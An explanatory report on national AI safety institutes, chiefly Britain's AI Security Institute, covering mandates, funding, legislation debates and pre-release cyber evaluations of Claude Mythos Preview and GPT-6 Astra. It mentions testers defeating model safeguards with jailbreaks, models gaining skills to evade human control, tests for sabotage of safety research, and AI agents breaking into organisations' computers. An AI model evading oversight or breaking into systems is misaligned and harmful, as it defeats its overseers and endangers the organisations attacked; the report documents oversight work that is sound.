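# National AI safety institutes: their mandates, voluntary assessments and public consultation

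## What national AI safety institutes are and what they are asked to do

An AI safety institute is a government body that researches and tests advanced AI systems for risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. By late 2026, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India, Australia and France each had one or something close to it, and the European Union had an AI Office that evaluates models and also enforces a law. Official names vary and keep changing. The British body has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025, and the American centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

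Most of these bodies cannot stop a release or order a company to hand over a model. What they achieve depends on the access companies grant them and on whether anyone in government acts on their findings.

### Regulators, standards bodies and company safety teams

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers. They were responsible for the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other ministries.

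A regulator makes or enforces binding rules, and the British government decided at the outset that its institute would do neither. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by DSIT, then the science and technology ministry, says that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release one. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) makes a comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute tests AI systems and sometimes publishes the data, but it cannot make a company change its system. The EU AI Office can go further because it enforces the EU AI Act, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out.

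Standards bodies write common procedures for a whole industry and seldom test one company's product. The safety institutes are not clearly separate from them. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and some critics whom Araujo and colleagues cite think the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. This criticism seems weaker for Britain, because in 2024 the British institute was the only one of the three that had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, which standards committees do not normally produce.

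A company's own safety team knows the model best and can change it, but the team works for the firm that wants to sell the model. DSIT wrote in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that no outsider could verify the results. Institutes exist largely to provide evaluation from outside the companies.

Araujo and colleagues think the lack of legal powers helped the early institutes stay small and expert, and avoid the political fights and heavy procedure that come with the power to punish. That was a fair reading in 2024, but the American centre's later history is less encouraging. The Associated Press reports that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. It also cites two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think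 closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings.

### From a British taskforce to a group of institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to build government expertise on the most capable AI models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads.

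The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the partners that had already agreed to work with it.

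The American government announced an institute the same month. Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024, according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) by METI, the Japanese economy ministry. The EU AI Office started work early that year. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that South Korea and Singapore introduced their institutes at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Governments at Seoul also agreed to link these bodies in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

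Britain strongly influenced the common pattern among these institutes. In July 2026 the British government abolished DSIT and moved the country's AI safety institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported.

### The vocabulary of testing and consultation

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one today. DSIT acknowledged in the founding paper that people dispute the term, and it also allowed the institute to examine narrower systems with high potential for harm.

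A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. In the simplest design, testers give the model tasks of known difficulty and count how many it completes. Britain's AI Security Institute collected two years of such results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the government department DSIT, models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that might require ten years of human experience. These figures are now a year old, and the field changes quickly.

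*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering out dangerous answers before the user sees them. A *safeguard evaluation* tests how well they withstand attempts to defeat them. The British testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, and measure how long it takes to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

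Tests are better at showing that a model can do a dangerous task than that it can't, because a failure may only mean that the testers set the model up badly. DSIT warned from the start that evaluators can underestimate a system. Testing has also become harder now that many models work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps without a human prompt for each. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the end result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. The agent could still have made a serious mistake along the way. DSIT wrote in 2023, before agents were common, that evaluations serve to improve understanding of a system and are not pass/fail tests.

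A *pre-deployment assessment* is testing of a model by an outside body before the model's public release. In most countries it depends on a *voluntary agreement*, under which a developer (a company that trains advanced models) gives an institute access without being legally required to. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

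The institutes also write guidance, and they consult the public as part of that work. During a *public comment* period, anyone, from a large developer to a private citizen, may send written views on a published draft or a set of questions. An American agency can also consult before it drafts anything by publishing a list of questions, called a *request for information*. The agency does not have to follow the comments it receives.

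### The usual tasks

The institutes' first task is to test models, and the British institute does more of this publicly than its counterparts. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

An institute also has to work out how to test, because no settled method exists. Much of this research is software engineering. Britain's AI Security Institute built a toolkit called Inspect for running evaluations and released it as open-source software, so that a university or another government can run the same kind of test. In June 2026 it released further parts of its evaluation software with an Engineering Playbook. Sharing software matters because two institutes that test the same model with different software can get different results, and nobody can then tell whether the model or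 the method caused the difference.

The American centre has put more weight on guidance. In July 2024 it published a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful general-purpose models. The draft covered the main kinds of misuse, ways for a company to decide how much risk is too much, and protection against theft of the model. Araujo and colleagues place it on the border between applied research and policy recommendation. That seems right, because a company can ignore the document, but customers and lawmakers can use it to judge the company's practice.

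Advice to government can be a private briefing or a public letter, such as the one the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Its staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read that conclusion out to a parliamentary committee the next day. The government then announced, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies. The institute had helped to set the prime minister's agenda although it has no legal powers. But the prime minister himself asked for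 the letter to be published, and an institute that depends on ministers cannot count on that every time.

Institutes work with other countries through the network and through agreements between pairs of institutes. Britain and Australia signed one in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do and work together on good practice for testing, and they may exchange staff. The agreement gives a young institute such as Australia's an easy way to learn from people who have run evaluations since 2023.

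### Why test before release, and why developers agree

In 2023, DSIT gave several reasons for government testing. Companies' own tests followed no common standard. Some tests, such as judging whether a model gives real help with a weapon, require knowledge that governments keep secret. Ministers would also struggle to write sensible rules for a technology they understood less well than the companies did.

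None of this strictly requires testing a model before release, but doing so gives the developer time to fix problems and others time to prepare. A developer can repair a weak safeguard while only its own staff and a few testers have the model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work, which anyone can then copy), it cannot take them back. After the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found strong cyber attack capabilities, the government wrote an open letter to businesses telling boards to take charge of their cyber defences, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The need to prepare has since become clearer. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely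 used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

It is less obvious why a company should agree to testing, and some of the answer is inference. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a government institute has bargaining power that a private tester lacks, because a company that refuses may face stricter enforcement later. Companies benefit too, because government testers bring the secret knowledge just mentioned and find weaknesses before criminals do. DSIT thought the institute could also serve as a trusted go-between, since competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other. Another reason is trust in the market. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed the British institute, argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that businesses will only use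 these technologies if they can trust them.

Some developers want stronger institutes. OpenAI, for example, has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may be acting out of public spirit, or it may prefer one federal tester to a patchwork of stricter authorities. Critics worry that an institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Araujo and colleagues list this risk to impartiality among the main objections to the institutes' design.

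### The institutes in late 2026

Funding for these bodies varies widely. The American centre receives $10 million a year, while the Associated Press puts the British institute's annual budget near $80 million. Older tables that list British funding as "£100 million until 2030" understate it, because under the founding paper the institute was to receive the taskforce's yearly funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million.

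In the table, a dagger (†) marks an entry not confirmed by the body's own publications or by reporting from 2026. A dash marks an item with no confirmed answer.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Latest budget | Tests unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office | Government decision | About $80 million a year; £120 million more pledged in October 2026 | Yes |
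| United States: CAISSI | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Government decision† | $10 million a year | Yes, by voluntary agreement† |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | IPA, a public technology agency | Government decision; central role under the 2024 innovation strategy | – | – |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; institute since May 2024† | Nanyang Technological University† | Government designation† | $37 million at set-up in 2022† | – |
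| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024† | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute† | Act of parliament† | – | – |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | 2024† | Federal industry ministry† | Government decision† | C$50 million, pledged in 2024† | – |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute† | 2025† | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology† | Government decision† | – | – |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced 2025†; active by May 2026 | Federal industry department† | Government decision† | – | – |
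| France: INESIA† | 2025† | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security† | Government decision† | – | – |
| European Union: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | EU AI Act, which it enforces | €46.5 million at set-up† | – |

The last column has few firm answers. Nearly every institute's plans include "evaluation", and in many cases this may mean testing models that anyone can already use, or writing testing guides for others.

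Japan's institute is mainly a coordinator, with twelve ministries and five public organisations taking part. Its main products, according to Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), are guides, including one on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and one on responding to AI incidents. In 2024 it announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on other institutes' tests, but by July 2026 it had an evaluation and research team. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurance company Sompo, so the institute has by design the close ties to business that worry critics elsewhere.

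Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre for trustworthy technology. Canada's institute funds and carries out research on the risks of advanced AI. The French body brings existing state laboratories and security experts together under one name. The French government has given innovation more weight than the first institutes did. India chose a hub with universities and research centres around it. The Japanese institute's list of the international network's ten members does not include India, but it does include Kenya, which is not in the table.

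## United Kingdom: an institute without statutory powers

The mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute comes from a policy paper that DSIT, then its parent ministry, presented in November 2023, not from an act of Parliament. The institute therefore has no legal powers over companies, and nothing in law prevents ministers from changing it. Since 2023 they have renamed it, cut part of its remit and moved it to another department.

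### The mandate

DSIT gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and helping companies, governments, researchers and the public share information.

The early evaluations were to cover four areas. The first was dual-use capabilities, which can serve an attacker as well as an honest user, for example in chemistry or hacking. The second was harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and effects on democracy. DSIT expected some of that work to happen after a model's release, using data on how people use it. The third was the safeguards of AI systems, which testers were to attack. The fourth was abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as a system deceiving the people in charge or copying itself without help.

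DSIT thought that evaluations might have "fundamental limitations" as a way of assessing risk, so it also asked for research into better tests and into safer development methods that companies had neglected. It wanted a clear channel for developers to tell the government about their systems, and it suggested a procedure for academics and the public to report harms. All of this sharing was to be voluntary.

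The institute's refusal to regulate models or certify them as safe made sense as part of a larger plan. DSIT wrote that a better understanding of AI would "inform our regulatory framework", which assumes that another body has regulatory powers and will use the institute's findings. Britain does not yet have such a body for frontier models, and most of the later argument about the institute is ultimately about that absence.

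The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". Its research covers the misuse of AI in cyber attacks, safeguards, and the ability of AI systems to act on their own or influence people. It also works on alignment (whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intend) and control (how people can oversee a system that does not).

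When the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, the prime minister also set up a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 body with a similar name, leads the government's overall AI strategy, including the use of AI for economic growth. In September Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer, became both its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two posts give the institute ready access to the prime minister, but also tie it more closely to people whose job is to promote the technology it tests.

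Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, criticised the reorganisation, warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". The risk of losing staff is greater for the institute than for most offices, because AI companies compete for the same specialists.

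### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Its new priorities were AI's use in developing chemical and biological weapons, in cyber attacks, and in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

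Kyle argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias or discrimination: "They are not politicians – nor should they be." He kept loss of human control among the institute's subjects, so its work was not limited to crime.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. Neither claim fits the founding paper very well, since DSIT had listed bias and discrimination among the first things to evaluate. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak had also promised in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme dangers.

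Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, told the newspaper that he could not tell whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses and that using them in defence can therefore endanger national security.

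Kyle had a point about who should judge bias. People disagree about what a fair answer is, and a team of testers inside a ministry has no special authority to settle the disagreement. But that is a reason to give the work to another body, and Birtwistle complained that he could not see one. The institute still studies some social questions, including AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

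### Staff, money and grants

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. That budget figure predates the £120 million the government pledged in October. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the government's total backing at £360 million. The institute also has priority access to the state's AI supercomputer programme, worth over £1.5 billion. It needs this access because running and modifying large models takes a lot of computing power.

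Many of the institute's leaders come from the organisations it deals with. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. They know how a frontier model is built and where to look for its faults. Outsiders might still wonder how hard they will press former colleagues, and the institute has no statutory duty to publish information that could answer that question.

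The AI Security Institute can also draw on more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In February 2026 it announced 60 projects under its Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. This part of its mandate does not depend on companies letting it test their next models, although some of the research may still need their help.

### What developers have promised

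The leading AI companies had pledged to give the institute's predecessor, the taskforce, priority access to their systems. In a 2023 paper that did not bind the companies, DSIT wrote that it would "seek" the same access for the institute, so that staff could carry out "unhindered safety evaluations" and share the results "as appropriate". DSIT also hoped that companies would lend staff to the institute and respond to its findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks".

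The agreement with Anthropic, which the UK government announced on the day of the renaming, is mostly about using AI rather than testing it. Anthropic made it with the Sovereign AI unit, a separate government team concerned with economic opportunity. The two sides were to share ideas on how AI could improve public services and to use it for scientific discovery, with a "continued focus" on responsible development. In an accompanying statement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would continue to work closely with the institute to research and evaluate what AI can do.

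The announcement does not set a date by which the institute should receive a new model, a minimum time for testing, or a rule on who may publish the results. It also does not specify what happens if Anthropic withdraws access or releases a model against the institute's advice. It gives both sides a reason to stay on good terms, since ministers hoped for growth and Amodei hoped that government agencies would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

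Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told an MP in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, told reporters that companies try to fix the faults his team finds and then report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us."

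In Munich, Kyle instructed the institute to test models from every country, whether or not their makers publish the weights, and said that Britain would share these results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The institute can download models with published weights, but it has to ask developers for access to closed ones. For some weeks in autumn 2026, its "long-standing arrangements" with developers did not get it access to the newest American models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes that phrase from a letter the institute published in September.

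### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute's main attempt to inform the public is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. DSIT presented it as hard evidence for a debate that had often relied on speculation. According to Computer Weekly, Narayan said the work with developers served to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used".

MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports the institute's 2025 results from tests of more than 30 models. Besides the 40-fold rise in the time needed to break safeguards, the institute found that models had far surpassed experts with doctorates in parts of chemistry and biology. Kyle had said in February that models first reached the level of such experts in 2024, on sets of exam-like questions. The institute also found that models had become better at the skills they would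 need to evade human control.

A report like this helps companies and lawmakers see where the technology is heading, and this one gave critics of the voluntary system official evidence to cite. It can do little about a model that a developer plans to release next week, unless someone sees the results in time and is able to act on them.

### The bill that did not come

Keir Starmer's Labour government promised comprehensive AI legislation, and lawyers expected a dedicated bill from 2024 onwards. None appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models.

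Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister defending the existing arrangement in the House of Commons in May 2026. The minister said that many regulations already apply to AI at the point of use, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under its rules on illegal content, and that the institute adds expertise and voluntary requirements. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

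Her example is awkward for both sides. The institute has no power to block a release, so better testing alone could not have prevented the images. But a law allowing it to block releases over weapons and cyber risks might not have prevented them either, because sexualised images are a different kind of harm. Those drafting a bill therefore have to decide which harms it should cover.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, proposed a wide-ranging law covering the whole life of an AI system, from design to use. It also proposed a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", in the words of the committee's chair, Alex Sobel. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains why the members thought existing law inadequate. Existing law applies mainly when someone uses a system, so responsibility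 falls much more on the user than on the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release, and the institute, which does test systems, has no statutory power.

Under the committee's plan, duties would increase with risk. Low-risk systems would face few requirements. Some uses would be illegal, including subliminal techniques and improper profiling, and the public would be consulted on the exact list. The regulator would write codes of practice and could impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The plan is closer to the European Union's AI Act than to anything Britain has tried.

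Sobel also introduced a much narrower proposal that month, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban AI systems that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or bypassing the human authorities, and restrict the resources needed to build them, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. It is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without government backing, and few such bills become law. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's lawyers expected the bill to go little further.

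### The package of October 2026

Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat at cabinet meetings, set out the government's position in a speech in west London on 12 October 2026. The speech followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. He told developers to listen to their own scientists and added, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He also confirmed that the institute was again testing the latest American models before release.

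Most of the package concerned Britain's own defences:

- The government would extend two trials in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in its computer systems. Its central monitoring service had meanwhile cut the time needed to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune.
- The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a programme across government against cyber attacks, and a new National Cyber Action Plan would follow, as Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports.
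- Officials would write procedures for incidents that involve AI agents, including ways to contain an agent and to support the people affected.
- Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to protect services such as hospitals. They would also examine how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package gave regulators no further powers, set no dates and placed no duty on the companies that build AI. Even incident reporting, the most modest idea, was still under consideration. It might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital or a water company, and not to the company that built the AI.

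Her objection is correct as a description of the package. The first measures on the list are practical and will probably do some good, but they protect the government from AI systems and impose no requirements on developers.

The argument for keeping access voluntary is that a legal order might obtain less than cooperation does. The institute says that its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, and that it supports their decisions about safety. A developer compelled by law could hand over only the model, and might consult its lawyers before telling a tester about a fault. Kyle's assurance in Munich that testing is "not a barrier to market access" fits this approach, since companies have less to fear from a tester that cannot fail them. Britain also has limited leverage. Narayan himself said that much of the technology the country will depend on "is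 being developed outside this country".

These arguments explain why voluntary testing has worked as well as it has, but they are weaker as a reason to have no law at all. Trust does not help when a developer refuses testing or when the developer's own government objects, although a British statute might not have changed the US government's position either. A duty to report incidents would be easier to impose, because it does not require the institute to see an unreleased model. Parliament could also leave the institute as it is and give the powers to another body.

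### Parliament and the prime minister in November

The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade recommended that division in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

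Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs found that companies set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and that each judges for itself whether its model has crossed its threshold. They listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal power to access models, no compulsory incident reporting, and poor protection for employees who raise concerns. The committee also wanted controls to apply during development, which fits the events of the summer, when agents broke into other organisations' systems while companies were still testing them internally.

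A separate regulator would spare the institute from having to punish the companies it works with, but some tension would remain. If the institute's evidence could lead to a ban, developers would have a reason to be more guarded with it, even if another body issued the ban. The committee would address this by making access a legal duty, at least for developers of systems that the law designates as high-risk.

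Burnham gave the latest indication of the government's thinking on 30 November, when he spoke to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair the Commons committees. He named four safeguards: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

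Two of the safeguards, incident reports and independent assessment, are close to what the Commons committee wants to put into law. Burnham has so far asked companies for openness and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He hopes other countries will agree to the safeguards in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit of 27–28 November 2027. The committee also supports international negotiations, but it warned ministers not to let these delay safeguards at home.

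## How a voluntary assessment runs: the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

By February 2024 the British institute had begun testing models before their release, and that April it and its American counterpart agreed to run some tests jointly. According to AISI's publication list, the first joint results appeared on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, followed on 18 December.

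*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that Claude, with access to bioinformatics software, matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences. In most cases the testers got past its safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI's model did worse than another OpenAI model in general reasoning and coding and had its own problems with reliability and tools, although its cyber risks were similar to Claude's.

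The tests have become much longer since then. In some, an agent now works alone on a simulated break-in that would take a professional days. Testers also study how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong, for example whether it would sabotage research on AI safety. The partnership with the American institute continues, and in July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

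### Agreement, access and time

An assessment begins with an agreement between the institute and a developer, and few details of these agreements are public. AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. The American centre has its own agreements. An agreement does not guarantee access to every new model, as AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.1 in autumn 2026.

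The AI Security Institute explained in October 2024 that it chooses to test models likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose systems of the day. It may receive a model in several states. A safeguard evaluation requires the finished product with all its filters. For a capability evaluation, the testers may switch off the developer's *classifiers*, separate filters that block dangerous requests, because a low score with them on might only mean that they had blocked the test requests.

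A developer can also hand over a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model from some point in its training. In 2025 AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and in spring 2026 it received two successive checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The second got stronger results than the first, so a test of one checkpoint may not show how the version customers eventually use will perform.

It also matters how much of the model's working the testers can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text known as the chain of thought, and testers read it to find out why a model did something. AISI could read some of GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning. But the ordinary interface, which provides only summaries, left out up to 80 per cent of them on long simulated cyber tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document in which a developer describes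 a new model's tests and risks.)

Test periods can be very short. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. According to the card, limited time reduced the depth of AISI's analysis of Astra's behaviour, but the card does not give the number of days. AISI did not finish testing Astra as an agent overseen by a monitoring system. A lack of time is a bigger problem now than in 2024, because testers have to find prompts and tools that suit the new model, repeat long attempts and review what the agent did.

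The Mythos Preview assessment is less well documented. AISI's two reports on it omit the terms of access, the date the model arrived, the number of days the testers had, and whether Anthropic's filters were running during the tests.

### The 32-step attack

The cyber tests start with "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. AISI has 95 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time, about a year after a model first completed one.

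OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent on expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, rather than the 73 per cent in AISI's earlier report. The difference between the two reports' scores for Mythos Preview is larger than the gap between the two models, so it would be unwise to rank them on these numbers.

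Each capture-the-flag task tests a narrow skill, but a real attack requires many skills in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The agent works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) per attempt.

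Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacking industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

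AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It also lists 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, one more than the first published count.

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because the agent starts with access, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. That seems fair. But the test probably also understated the model's ability, because results were still improving when the agents reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a criminal group or a state could pay for more.

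AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not determine by how much, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI has also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the expert times for the rest are estimates.

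### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts is a success rate of 30 per cent, but the model's true rate could be quite different. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. Its lower end is the true rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare. For three successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. For the newer checkpoint, which had six successes in ten attempts, it runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

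The intervals overlap so much that the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time. The results on Cooling Tower are better evidence, since the newer checkpoint finished it three times and no model had finished it before.

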